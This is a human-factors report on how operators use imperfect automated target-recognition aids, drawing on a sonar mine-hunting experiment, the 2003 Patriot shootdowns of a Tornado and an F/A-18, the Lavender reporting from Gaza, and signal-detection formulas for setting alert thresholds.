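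The researchers built a copy of the operators' working software and used sonar data from practice missions. They inserted ten synthetic targets into each of six stretches of seabed. Five were of the "primary" type, which operators had orders to find first, and the other five were of two other types that they also had to report. Operators scrolled through the scan for up to three hours, drew a box around each suspicious object, chose its type and rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

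The aid drew dashed circles around objects that might be of the primary type, and operators had to accept or reject each circle before classifying the object. The aid missed some targets and circled some harmless objects, at rates meant to match equipment already in service. Smith and colleagues withhold both rates for security reasons and say only that the aid cued a high proportion of the primary targets. Readers therefore cannot calculate the aid's PPV or the score an operator would have got by accepting every circle.

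Each operator worked four sessions, starting at about 7 a.m., 6 p.m., 12:30 a.m. and 7 a.m. the next day. They worked without the aid in one of the first two sessions and with it in the other three.

| | No aid, rested | Aid, rested | Aid, after midnight | Aid, next morning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primary targets found | 78.7% | 79.4% | 80.5% | 78.3% |
| False alarm rate | 80.2% | 82.1% | 72.7% | 72.7% |
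| Correct cues accepted | – | 78% | 83% | 81% |
| False cues accepted | – | 27% | 21% | 23% |
| Time taken | 89 min | 103 min | 84 min | 73 min |
| Average confidence in false alarms (1–5) | 2.17 | 2.11 | 2.19 | 2.46 |
| Trust in the aid (1–7) | – | 3.40 | 3.20 | 2.91 |

Rested operators found almost exactly as many primary targets with the aid as without it. They took 14 minutes longer on average with the aid, although the statistical evidence for a real difference was weak.

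Smith and colleagues calculated the false alarm rate by dividing false alarms by the sum of false alarms and correct rejections. They counted a correct rejection only when an operator correctly labelled one of the other target types or turned down a false cue, so the rate leaves out all the rocks that operators rightly passed over. Without the aid, an operator who labelled four of the other targets correctly and wrongly marked 16 objects would have a rate of 80%. A rate that high therefore doesn't mean that operators marked 80% of the harmless objects on the seabed.

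This definition also distorts the measure of how well operators told targets from other objects. Smith and colleagues used A′, which runs from 0 to 1, where 0.5 means guessing, and found 0.55 without the aid and 0.58 with it. Trained operators are surely better than that at recognising mines, as shown by their average confidence ratings of about 3.6 for correct detections and 2.1 for false alarms. They seem to have set themselves a low threshold, marking anything suspicious and using the rating to record their doubts.

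### Why sensible use did not find more

When rested, operators accepted 78% of the aid's correct cues and 27% of its false ones, which corresponds to a d′ of about 1.4 for telling the two apart. The d′ was about 0.1 for the students who followed arrows in a headset. Smith and colleagues conclude that the operators were reasonably sceptical of the aid, neither ignoring it nor following it blindly.

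Without the aid, operators found 78.7% of the primary targets. With it, they accepted 78.3% of the circles that were correctly placed on one. A correctly placed circle removes the need to search, so if searching had been the difficulty, operators should have accepted far more than 78%. Apparently, they usually noticed the targets even without the aid, and their misses came mainly from deciding that an object wasn't a target or was a different type. A circle does little to help with that decision unless the operator treats it as evidence about what the object is.

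According to Meyer's analysis, the operators should have treated it that way. But they had no information about how often the cues were right, and the software marked near-certain mines and doubtful rocks with the same dashed circle. If the aid marks many rocks, it is sensible for operators to doubt each circle, but they will also reject some real mines. A low threshold makes this more likely because each cue is then weaker evidence of a mine. Outsiders cannot judge whether these operators rejected too many cues, because the aid's error rates are secret.

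The task also left operators little chance to save time. The aid marked only the primary type, as the researchers told them, so they had to search the whole seabed for the other two types, just as the tank gunners had to search for civilians whom their aid ignored. The aid therefore added a decision about every circle without reducing the search.

The operator and the aid may also have failed on the same objects, because both depended on the same sonar data and a synthetic target with a faint shadow among rocks would be hard for either. This is a guess, since Smith and colleagues don't report how many uncued targets the operators found or how many cued targets they would have missed unaided.

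The experiment may have missed a modest benefit. Each session had only five primary targets, so finding one more or one fewer changed an operator's hit rate by 20 percentage points. Even across all 36 operators, who together faced 180 primary targets in each condition, a gain of a few points would be hard to detect, though it could matter greatly if the targets were real mines. The result does count against a large improvement like the one tank gunners got from a perfect aid while they were busy with a robot. The sonar operators had plenty of time and only one task, which they already knew how to do.

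### Twenty-four hours awake

Mine hunters often inspect sonar data after a long day of launching and watching the vehicles that collect it. By the last session, the operators in San Diego scored 8.05 on a nine-point sleepiness scale, compared with about 4 when rested. A model based on wristband data estimated their alertness at 58 out of 100, where scores below 70 indicate a high risk of accidents.

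Even so, the operators' hit rate stayed near 80%, their false alarm rate fell, and they finished sooner with each session. They also accepted correct and false cues at about the same rates as before. The experiment cannot show that the aid sustained their performance, because nobody worked without it at night. In an earlier experiment by the same laboratory, operators had also kept up their performance through a night without an aid. Smith and colleagues think the operators' expertise and growing practice explain the result better.

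Average trust in the aid fell from 3.40 to 2.91 on a seven-point scale, although operators' behaviour showed no such decline. Ratings of distrust, which the researchers scored separately, stayed the same. Smith and colleagues lean towards fatigue as the cause, partly because the operators' sense of familiarity with the aid did not change. They acknowledge in their conclusion that repeated use could have had the same effect. Operators may have become less impressed with an aid that kept marking rocks. Trust also fell in the experiment with the co-commander, whose participants spent less than two hours on the task and had no reason to be exhausted.

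The more worrying change was in the operators' confidence. It stayed the same for correct detections but rose for false alarms, from 2.11 when rested to 2.46 after a night awake, so the ratings became less useful for telling which marks were right. On a real mission, these ratings help determine what the navy sends to confirm or destroy a suspected mine. The case for a low threshold assumes that operators can mark everything suspicious and somebody can then filter out the false alarms with little effort. In this experiment, tired operators found no fewer targets, but their ratings made the false alarms harder to filter out.

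Smith and colleagues suggest that the aid could show its confidence in each cue, which might help operators judge both the object and their own certainty, but they did not test this. A score beside each circle would at least distinguish probable mines from objects marked only because the aid's threshold was low. Operators could then spend longer on the probable mines without overlooking the other objects.

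## False alarms accepted in war: Patriot in 2003 and target lists in Gaza

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, crews of the US Army's Patriot missile system had seen many false alarms and still shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen. In Gaza, according to journalists, Israeli officers approved targets from a computer-generated list that they knew to be wrong about a tenth of the time, though the Israeli military disputes that account. The cry-wolf effect and the earlier results suggest instead that soldiers who see many false alarms will stop acting on them. The trained sonar operators rejected about three quarters of their aid's false cues, and the Illinois students with a false-alarm-prone gauge aid rejected about two thirds of theirs.

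### What a Patriot crew has to go on

Patriot defends an area against aircraft and missiles. Its radar tracks objects in the sky, its computer classifies them, and two soldiers in a truck-mounted control station watch the results as symbols on their screens. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, describes two modes. In semi-automatic mode the system fires only if an operator authorises it, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it.

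John Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s. He writes that its automatic mode came from Safeguard, an earlier system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where many more things can confuse a computer, and the Army at first told units not to use the automatic mode. That changed after Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991, because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for operators to control each step.

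In 2003 Patriot's task was to stop ballistic missiles, though it could also defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's transmissions. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, reported that Patriot units engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and that none did any damage. But coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days, more than 4,000 for every missile.

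With that ratio, a "missile" classification is more likely to be right than wrong only if a real missile is over 4,000 times as likely to trigger it as a friendly aircraft. Part of the evidence came from Identification Friend or Foe (IFF), a radio system that queries an aircraft and waits for a coded reply. Like the rifle interrogators, IFF can positively identify only friends, since silence can mean an enemy or a friend with a broken transponder. If one friendly aircraft in 100 failed to reply, silence would be only 100 times as likely from a missile as from a friend. The object's flight path would then have to be over 40 times as likely for a missile as for a friend.

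### The Tornado

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) gives the Royal Air Force Board of Inquiry's account of the first shootdown. Late on 22 March 2003, two Tornados were returning from Iraq to an air base in Kuwait. The second had just begun its descent when a Patriot crew saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming directly towards them. The crew's IFF query got no reply, so they fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed. Both men in the aircraft died.

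The computer's rules for recognising anti-radiation missiles were very broad because their designers had based them on the many types available worldwide. In the terms of the laboratory experiments, the threshold was low, and a Tornado descending to its own base fitted the rules. The board thought the rules should have been much tighter and based on the types Iraq was known to have.

The board concluded that the Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit instruments did not show. It found no firm evidence that the aircraft had answered any query during the mission. The battery could query aircraft in an encrypted mode but did not have the codes for the unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used. The board counted the missing codes as a contributory factor, although a power failure might have kept the Tornado from answering in either mode.

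The crew's IFF query also gave them less independent evidence than it seemed to, because the lack of an IFF reply was already one of the features the computer used to classify missiles. They had few other sources of evidence. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and the crew could reach their headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. The board thought that a wider picture of the airspace would probably have helped them recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF.

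According to the board, the crew had about a minute to decide, and if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), an Army report, puts the time at less than ten seconds. Neither account explains when its count begins. The board called the crew fully trained, while FlightGlobal, an aviation news site, called them newly trained. Both may be right, because the board criticised the content of the training, which had taught crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had not concentrated on recognising false alarms.

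### The F/A-18

After a Patriot battery shot down the Tornado, some commanders wanted another check before any missile launched. Hawley writes that they kept the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone made them ready.

On 2 April a false ballistic missile track appeared. Investigators later attributed it to electromagnetic interference between radars or from other equipment. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, he meant only to prepare, and either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries below him were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired. Hawley believes the interceptor searched for a nonexistent missile and found a US Navy F/A-18 instead. The pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, died.

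US Central Command, which ran the war, gave a different account, summarised in the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). In this version, one battery mistook the aircraft for an Iraqi missile and told the headquarters, which made the same mistake. A second battery then also detected the "missile" and decided it was heading for them. The operators became "increasingly confident that they were all detecting the same hostile missile", and the headquarters ordered the launch.

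The two accounts disagree about whether the track the operators saw was a misidentified aircraft or no real object at all, and whether the headquarters ordered them to fire or only to get ready. The evidence may not be good enough to settle either point. In *Blue On Blue*, an investigation for a Dallas television station, Riggs (2004) reported that none of the battalion's electronic data recorders were working. His unnamed sources support Hawley's version of the order.

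Agreement between stations was weaker evidence than the operators thought. If three stations each produced a false track once in 1,000 occasions, independently, all three would do so together once in a billion. If one source of interference affected all three, or the same software misread the same aircraft, they could agree on a false track as often as once in 1,000 occasions. The square-root formula for a soldier and an aid also assumes uncorrelated information, and that assumption probably failed here. An operator with seconds left would still have seen three matching reports as strong confirmation.

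According to Riggs's sources, White's lead aircraft was still flying when it too appeared as a missile on the screens of a battery about 100 miles further south. Officers there had orders to launch, but because they were further to the rear, they had more time. They checked the flight data first and held their fire. Operators could call up a display showing whether an object was moving at the speed of a missile or an aircraft, and Riggs reports that the battery nearer the front fired before anyone could check it. If this is accurate, a few more seconds and a look at the flight data were enough for the second battery to avoid firing by mistake.

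### Hundreds of false tracks

Riggs had spent weeks with a Patriot battalion before and during the invasion, and saw some of its false alarms. Once, soldiers were watching the symbol of an incoming missile when an employee of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, burst in and shouted at them not to shoot. The soldiers told Riggs that they had almost shot down a Navy F/A-18. More often the tracks were "spurious", with nothing there. Commanders said that they had seen nothing like this before Kuwait, and Raytheon's trainer could not make the system reproduce the false tracks for crews to practise on.

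Riggs quotes an internal Army report which found that a battery in Jordan had met the problem before the invasion, but nobody had told the units supporting the Marines in Kuwait. CBS News cited an Army report as evidence that the problem went beyond Riggs's battalion. *"Hundreds" of Patriot False Alarms* (Military.com, 2004) includes a log entry from about 12 hours before the Tornado's loss, in which a battery "auto engaged a spurious track. Missile fired before they could override."

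Riggs puts the number of false missile tracks in the hundreds. If there were only 200, nine of 209 missile tracks were real, a PPV of about 4%. This figure is rough because several batteries may have tracked the same missile or the same false target. Hawley counts 11 engagements by US units, nine against missiles and two against friendly aircraft, so 82% were correct. His count does not seem to include the log entry about the spurious track.

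The gap between 4% and 82% suggests that the crews ignored most of the false tracks, as expected from laboratory studies. Even counting the spurious engagement, Patriot units fired at three of at least 200 false tracks, or no more than 1.5%, while the Illinois students accepted 35% of false alarms. The comparison is loose because a battery in automatic mode may fire without anyone accepting the alarm, as apparently happened with the spurious track. Of the three, only the Tornado is clearly a case in which a crew looked at a false classification and chose to shoot.

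Riggs's sources also say that the soldiers' experience of false tracks did not protect White because the track that led to his death looked unlike any false track they had seen before. It appeared at several batteries, with a launch point in Iraq and a predicted impact on the soldiers' own battery. People who learn to dismiss unconvincing false alarms may become more willing to believe a convincing one. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado saw a different symbol, that of an anti-radiation missile, and the published accounts do not show whether they had ever seen a false one.

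The next day, according to the same sources, the battery that had shot down the F/A-18 saw 15 ballistic missiles on its screen at once. It had lost contact with headquarters and had authority to fire, but its commanders no longer trusted the system and did nothing. The tracks were probably friendly aircraft, so the commanders' distrust probably saved lives. If one had been a real missile, the people the battery was protecting could have died.

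Much of this comes from one reporter and his unnamed sources. He had left the battery before it fired on White, and his reporting gives the Tornado's classification as a cruise missile in one place and a ballistic missile in another. His accounts of events he witnessed are stronger, and Hawley reports from the Army's own records that tests had already shown Patriot misclassifying objects.

### What the investigators blamed

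Central Command attributed the Tornado's loss to a failed transponder and found no negligence by the crew, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British board agreed that the transponder had failed but also listed faults in nearly every part of the American operation. The transponder explanation is incomplete because the US military knew that IFF was unreliable. The Defense Science Board wrote that IFF's encrypted mode had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) describes an Army briefing that refers to the "low reliability" of electronic identification.

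| Source | Main causes | Judgement on the operators |
|---|---|---|
| RAF board (Tornado) | Broad classification rules, doctrine and training, missing communications and codes, the Tornado's IFF, routing | Followed their rules of engagement |
| Central Command (both) | The Tornado's transponder; three stations confirming one another's mistake over the F/A-18 | No negligence over the Tornado, no discipline over the F/A-18 |
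| Defense Science Board (both) | Poor IFF, weak links between air defence systems, largely automatic operation | Trained to trust the software |
| Hawley (both) | Automation designed without regard for its operators, known errors left out of training, rote drills | Did what the Army had trained them to do |

Hawley writes that the Army's own board of inquiry recommended a formal reprimand for the tactical director in the F/A-18 case, because he could have stopped the engagement after launch. Hawley thought this unfair and an example of hindsight bias. Central Command eventually took no disciplinary action. The board also criticised the Army's "blind faith in technology" and thought Patriot too lethal for crews with such limited training.

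Hawley has an interest in this argument, since an unpublished paper he wrote in 1992 warned against relying on the automatic mode. But the Defense Science Board also recommended giving operators more control. Hawley's most important finding on false alarms is that operators' training never covered the errors found in tests. In the experiments, people usually learned either that the aid was unreliable or which mistakes it would make. Patriot crews learned to trust their system, and some then discovered its errors for themselves in Kuwait.

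After a Patriot shot down the F/A-18, the Air Force withdrew Patriot units' authority to fire without its permission, even in self-defence. The Army later added a setting called Weapon Safe, which stops the system from firing until an operator explicitly consents, as Hawley explains in *Not by widgets alone* (2011), an article for Armed Forces Journal. Weapon Safe would have helped in the F/A-18 case if the crew really was ordered only to get ready. It would have made no difference to the Tornado, because that crew chose to fire. In 2006, Hawley's team tested new software and a new command centre, and still saw simulated shootdowns of friendly aircraft far too often. The team attributed many of them to the same human problems as in 2003.

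### The Lavender reports

The Patriot investigators had wreckage, surviving operators and two governments willing to publish findings. Much less is public about the Israeli military's use of software in Gaza, and the main claims come from anonymous officers. Yuval Abraham's *'Lavender'* (2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine and the Hebrew site Local Call, draws on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war that began in October 2023.

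The officers said that Lavender scored people in Gaza by how closely their data resembled those of known members of the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and that it had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants in the first weeks of the war. As they described it, this is not target recognition in the sense of finding a vehicle in an image. The people they described as wrongly marked included police and civil defence workers, relatives of militants, people who shared a militant's name, and someone using a phone that had once belonged to a militant.

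According to the article, the army approved wide use of the list about two weeks into the war, after staff had checked a random sample of several hundred names and found the software right about 90% of the time. If the other 10% were not militants, a list of 37,000 would include about 3,700 people who were not. With a sample of 300, the true error rate could be between about 7% and 13%, assuming that the staff judged each name correctly. They presumably checked the names against the army's own intelligence, which may have contained the same mistakes as the software's data.

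The officers also said that the number of people marked depended on the army's cutoff for counting someone as an operative, which changed. An error rate measured at one cutoff does not hold at another. Suppose, with invented figures, that software scores 100,000 people, of whom 5,000 are militants. At a strict cutoff it marks 80% of the militants and 0.5% of everyone else, which gives 4,000 correct names and 475 wrong ones, an error rate of 11%. If the army lowers the cutoff until the software marks 2% of the others, it also marks about 91% of the militants. The list then has about 4,570 correct names and 1,900 wrong ones, an error rate of 29%.

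One officer said that he spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving a strike, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. Because the armed groups have few or no women in their ranks, a woman on the list was an obvious mistake. But this check would miss most of the errors the officers described, because most of the people wrongly listed would have been men. An officer who knows only that a target is male can barely tell militants from other men (his d′ is almost zero), so his review adds almost nothing to the software's output.

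The Israeli military rejected this account in statements to +972 and to *The Guardian*, which published its own report on the same interviews. The military said it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or predicts whether a person is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people it may attack. It also said analysts must examine each target independently to confirm that it meets the definitions in international law and in the military's own directives.

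Both sides agree that analysts used something called Lavender, but they disagree about what it produced and how carefully anyone checked the results. In a September 2024 question-and-answer document on the Israeli military's digital tools, Human Rights Watch also described Lavender as scoring people by their suspected membership of an armed group, and criticised its use. Human Rights Watch had no access to the system and drew partly on the earlier reporting, so its account does not independently confirm the error rate or the 20-second checks. The officers' accounts are detailed and broadly consistent, but six people cannot establish how a whole army worked. The military's denial is also compatible with some of what they described, because directives can require an independent check that officers do not carry out.

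### If the officers are right

If the officers' account is accurate, it conflicts with the laboratory results less directly than it seems to. An aid whose alerts are right 90% of the time is not very prone to false alarms by the standards of the experiments, and a participant with only points at stake would usually do well to accept its alerts. In Gaza, accepting a false alarm could kill the person wrongly marked and anyone with him.

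The participants could also check the aid against a gauge, a picture or a figure in the terrain, but membership of an armed group is not visible in that way. An officer who doubted a name would have had to read the intelligence behind it, and according to the article, the army did not require this. The Patriot crews had slightly more to go on, because missiles and aircraft fly at different speeds, but they had to read the speed from the same radar that had produced the false track.

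A Patriot crew that waited might have died if the missile was real, but no comparable threat forced an intelligence officer checking names for the Gaza target lists to decide in 20 seconds. At that speed, one person could check 37,000 names in about 206 hours. Spending an hour on each name would take 37,000 hours, or about 18 people working for a year. If the account is right, the checks were short because commanders wanted many targets and assigned few people to review them.

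The officers also lacked feedback. A student in the 2007 Illinois experiment saw a red flash after every mistake, but a strike on a misidentified man doesn't show that he wasn't a militant. Abraham's sources said the army had dropped its usual check of who had been killed in strikes on low-ranking targets. Under those conditions, an officer could approve hundreds of false alarms and never learn to distrust the aid. The Patriot crews learned within hours that they had shot down a friendly aircraft, because one was missing.

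Finally, the experimenters asked people for their own judgement, while officers work under orders. Abraham's sources said they had approval to adopt the list without examining why each name was on it. An officer might therefore distrust the software and still approve its targets. Approval would then reflect obedience or workload, and would not show whether the officer trusted the software.

### Human checking before Congress in 2026

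Lyngaas (2026), in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, reports for CNN that the US military has used AI more in its war with Iran than in any earlier conflict, including software that sifts intelligence and flags possible targets for commanders. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told senators that "humans make decisions" and that AI does not make lethal decisions. According to Lyngaas, the law holds commanders responsible for such decisions but does not explicitly limit where in the process they may use AI.

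Some Democrats in Congress have asked whether AI was partly at fault for a US strike that hit an Iranian elementary school in February 2026. Iranian state media reported that at least 168 children were killed. The lawmakers' questions are not evidence that software selected the school, so the strike can't be used as an example of people accepting a false alarm.

At a hearing on AI in military targeting on 16 September 2026, witnesses warned the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the US House of Representatives, that a person's approval may not be enough to ensure human control over decisions that AI supports (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, Military Times). Hegseth's assurance and this warning can both be true. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado made the final decision themselves, but they had a minute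 or less to make it, and their radar screen showed a missile symbol.

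## Setting the threshold of an aid that helps select targets

Patriot's designers made the rules for recognising anti-radiation missiles very broad, and the officers who described Lavender said that the Israeli army moved Lavender's cutoff during the war. Signal detection theory has a formula for choosing a cutoff. The formula gives very different cutoffs for an aid that warns of an attack and an aid that proposes whom to attack, but it doesn't take account of the person who checks the alerts.

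### The best cutoff for the aid alone

Engineers can express a cutoff as a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely a score is to come from a target than from anything else. The best cutoff is

β = [(1 − p) / p] × [(value of a correct rejection + cost of a false alarm) / (value of a hit + cost of a miss)]

As before, p is the base rate, so the first bracket gives the odds that there is no target. In the 1,000 scenes, of which 20 contain a target, those odds are 49 to 1. The second bracket compares how much a right answer matters in the two kinds of scene. Its upper half adds the value of a correct rejection to the cost of a false alarm, which gives the difference between a right and a wrong answer in an empty scene. The lower half does the same for a scene with a target. The earlier rules for a mine hunter's aid and for a soldier with a rifle interrogator are versions of this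 formula that leave out the values of correct answers.

Choosing a threshold means accepting some ratio between the stakes in a scene with a target and those in an empty one, even if nobody calculates it. The formula can also be used to find that ratio from the threshold. The lenient threshold in the 1,000 scenes, with a β of about 0.6, is best if the stakes are about 80 times as high in a scene with a target as in an empty one. The strict threshold, with a β of about 12, is best if they are about four times as high.

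Colcombe's (2006) dissertation on cockpit warnings of nearby aircraft, *Integrating Imperfect Automated Aids into a Multi-Task Situations*, describes a conflict in setting the threshold. Collisions are rare, which favours a high threshold, but catastrophic, which favours the low one that designers usually choose. Colcombe adds that the consequences of a missed collision are clear, while those of many false alarms are "more elusive".

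The first bracket, the odds against a target, also changes from place to place. If one scene in 500 held a target instead of one in 50, the odds would be 499 to 1, and the aid would need about ten times as much evidence for each alert. A threshold that suits a front line can therefore be far too low for a town behind it, where targets are rarer.

### When a false alarm can kill

Suppose an aid watches for attackers around a vehicle, and the crew responds to an alert by looking or taking cover. A false alarm wastes a few seconds, but a miss may get the crew killed, so a miss might be 100 times as bad. If the same detector instead proposes people or vehicles to attack, a false alarm might be five times as bad as a miss, because it may lead to the death of a civilian or a comrade, while somebody may still find a missed enemy later. The table applies these invented ratios to the detector from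 the 1,000 scenes.

| Relative cost of the errors | Best β | Targets marked, out of 20 | False alarms in 980 empty scenes | Alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miss 100 times as bad | 0.5 | 19 | 109 | 15% |
| Both equally bad | 49 | 11 | 3 | 81% |
| False alarm five times as bad | 245 | 7 | fewer than 1 | 94% |

At the first setting, the aid should mark anything with more than a 1% chance of being a target, and at the last, only things with at least an 83% chance, so no single cutoff comes close to serving both purposes.

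The harm a false alarm does depends on how people respond to it. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado saw a warning of an incoming missile and responded by firing, so their false alarm was as deadly as a wrong proposal to attack. A low threshold makes sense for a warning only if the first response is harmless.

Time also affects the choice. Colcombe points out that a collision warning makes more errors the earlier it sounds, while one that sounded just before the crash could always be right but would leave no time to turn. Waiting therefore improves the aid's sensitivity but leaves less time to act. A crew under attack can't wait long, but people who choose targets for a later strike often can, and they would usually do better to collect more evidence than to lower the threshold.

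Very strict settings are hard for testers to verify. In the last row, the aid raises a false alarm in about one in 2,400 empty scenes. To be 95% sure that the rate was that low, testers would have to run the aid on more than 7,000 empty scenes without a false alarm. The calculated rate also depends on the bell curves holding for the rarest scores, where designers have the least data.

### Adding the person who checks

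With an aided system, a wrongful engagement (an attack on something that is not a target) happens only if the aid marks the wrong thing and a person then accepts the cue. If nobody attacks unmarked objects,

wrongful engagements = empty scenes × F × share of false cues accepted

targets engaged = scenes with a target × H × share of true cues accepted

In this invented example, the careful users accept 10% of false cues and 60% of true ones, which corresponds to a d′ of about 1.5 for telling them apart.

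| Per 1,000 scenes | False cues | Wrongful engagements | True cues | Targets engaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient threshold, careful users | 98 | about 10 | 19 | about 11 |
| Strict threshold, careful users | about 10 | about 1 | about 15 | about 9 |
| Strict threshold, users who accept every cue | about 10 | about 10 | about 15 | about 15 |

The lenient aid with careful users leads to about ten wrongful engagements, and so does the strict aid with users who accept every alert, although the lenient aid raises ten times as many false alarms. If a commander switches from the lenient setting to the strict one and users stop checking because the alerts are now right much more often, wrongful engagements will stay at about ten instead of falling to one as he expected.

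If a wrongful engagement is five times as bad as letting an enemy go, a unit that never fired would have a loss of 20, one for each enemy it spared. The loss is close to 60 with the lenient aid, about 16 with the strict aid and careful users, and about 55 with the strict aid and users who accept everything. Whether the strict aid is better than never firing therefore depends on how carefully people use it.

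Acceptance is likely to change with the threshold. Meyer's rational user should accept an alert more readily when 60% of alerts are right than when 16% are. The false cues that clear a strict cutoff also look most like targets, so a person who studies the same image will find them harder to reject. Setter and colleagues' radar analysts marked more non-targets when their system was more reliable, and Knocton and colleagues' informed students seem to have discounted markers slightly when more of them were false.

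The share of false cues that people accepted has ranged from no more than about 1.5% for Patriot units in 2003 to 87% for students tested by Warden and colleagues. A designer therefore can't take an acceptance rate from one system or threshold and apply it to another. Nobody can tell whether a setting is better than the one next to it without measuring how users respond to it.

### Alerts that show how sure the aid is

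A detector can use two cutoffs at once and give each alert a grade. If the aid in the 1,000 scenes called everything above the strict cutoff "probable" and everything between the two cutoffs "possible", its users would see this:

| Label | Targets | Non-targets | Share that are targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probable | about 15 | about 10 | 60% |
| Possible | about 4 | about 88 | 5% |
| No alert | 1 | 882 | 0.1% |

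The labels help a rational soldier a great deal. Suppose the soldier has a d′ of 1.5, judges independently of the aid and thinks a wrongful engagement five times as bad as letting an enemy go. Without labels, the lenient aid gives him 117 identical cues, 98 of them false, so he should fire only if what he sees is at least about 26 times as likely if the object is a target than if it isn't. He would then engage one or two of the 20 targets. With labels, the required ratio is only about 3.4 for a "probable" cue, so he would engage about seven targets, with less than one wrongful engagement. He would almost never fire at a "possible" cue, but it would still tell him where to look.

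Du and colleagues review experiments with such graded alerts, which researchers call likelihood alarms, and conclude that real users generally trusted and depended more on the alerts with the higher likelihood. They cite an exception, a 2017 study by Fletcher and colleagues in which rings on a simulated sonar display showed how likely each return was to be a target. The rings did not seem to improve participants' overall ability to tell targets from noise.

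In Colcombe's four experiments, people used a display of nearby traffic while keeping a cursor on target or holding information in memory. She varied the alerts' threshold, whether they had two or three stages, and whether people saw or heard them. Aids with more false alarms made performance on the other task worse, and the extra stage did not reduce this effect.

Her result is consistent with the calculation above, because a grade helps people decide whether to believe an alert but doesn't stop the alert from interrupting them. Colcombe found that sounds in particular drew attention quickly to the alert and away from the other task. An aid might therefore show its "possible" cues silently on the screen and use sound only for "probable" ones, although her experiments don't show how many silent cues a busy crew would overlook.

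### Telling users how often the aid is right

Designers can also leave the alerts unchanged and tell users how well the aid has performed. Du and colleagues use granularity and directness to explain why the choice of figure matters. A figure is granular if it applies to a particular situation, such as an alert, and direct if people can act on it without combining it with anything else. Predictive values are both. The overall success rate is direct but not granular, while hit and correct-rejection rates are granular but not direct, because people must combine them with the base rate.

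Participants in the drone experiment lost time when they checked the aid, because they could see only one of their two tasks at a time and switching took half a second. As the two ideas predict, they did worst with the hit and correct-rejection rates.

Earlier studies had produced conflicting results on whether it helps to tell people how reliable an aid is, and Du and colleagues suggest that this is partly because the studies gave people different figures. In Walliser and colleagues (2016), people who supervised four drones with ATR did better when they knew the aid's overall success rate. Bagheri and Jamieson (2004) told people, in effect, the hit rate of a monitoring aid ("slightly under 100%", for example) and saw no clear benefit.

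Soldiers who are given a predictive value also need to know how to respond to an alert. Du and colleagues write that the airport officer whose alarms are right 16% of the time need check only 16 bags out of every 100 alarms, leaving aside the harm of a missed threat and the burden of a check. But the officer doesn't know which 16 hold a threat, and checking 16 at random would find only about a sixth of the threats. The officer should check every alarm if 16% of the harm of a missed threat exceeds the burden of a check, and otherwise none. A soldier who learned only that 84% of alerts were false might stop checking them, even if the stakes justified checking every one. The briefing should therefore pair the PPV with an instruction on how to respond to each kind of alert. It would also need updating whenever the base rate changed, as the rifle experiments showed.

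### Separate thresholds, and who may move them

The simplest design gives warning and attack separate cutoffs, because the two call for such different ones. The aid could direct a camera or a soldier's eyes to anything above the low cutoff, while the fire-control system would offer an object as a target only above the high one, or only after a second source had confirmed it. The Army's Weapon Safe setting for Patriot separates the two steps differently, by requiring an operator's consent to fire. One risk of separate thresholds is that soldiers may come to treat the second signal as permission to fire, although two in five of even the "probable" cues in the 1,000 scenes are wrong.

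Monfort and colleagues recommended limits on soldiers setting the threshold themselves, but had no direct evidence of what soldiers would choose. The decision could be divided according to the formula's two brackets. A soldier on the spot may know better than any designer how many enemies are nearby, which belongs in the first bracket. The consequences in the second bracket also fall on other people. A soldier who lowers the threshold reduces his own risk of missing an attacker but raises the risk to civilians and comrades, so he is badly placed to judge that trade-off alone.

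An army could let a soldier enter the expected threat level and have the software calculate the cutoff from a cost ratio that the army had fixed. He could still misjudge the threat, and a frightened crew would probably overestimate it, so the range of threat levels he could enter would need a limit. Commanders need limits too, because if the officers' account of Lavender is right, the cutoff moved because of decisions made far above the people who approved the targets.

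### Testing the crew with the aid

The Army has started to collect the kind of evidence needed to set thresholds. *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems* (Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes a programme run by an Army laboratory at Picatinny Arsenal, New Jersey. In it, 114 soldiers took part in tabletop games, simulations, field exercises and live-fire trials with armed drones and four-legged robots. Researchers spent a month with soldiers before, during and after one exercise and recorded them as they planned, fought and reviewed their missions. They copied errors from the live exercises into the simulation, where they also measured how much soldiers relied on the machines.

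The published account covers methods, has no results on false alarms or misses, and shows how hard such work is. In one live-fire trial, soldiers were to use drones that succeeded to different degrees, but the trial ended when all three drones had broken. Because of a malfunction in the robot trial, only four of six soldiers completed a practice round. It was unclear whether the team's new trust questionnaire measured trust. Even with a good questionnaire, researchers would still need to record which cues soldiers accepted, because trust ratings often did not match behaviour in the earlier experiments.

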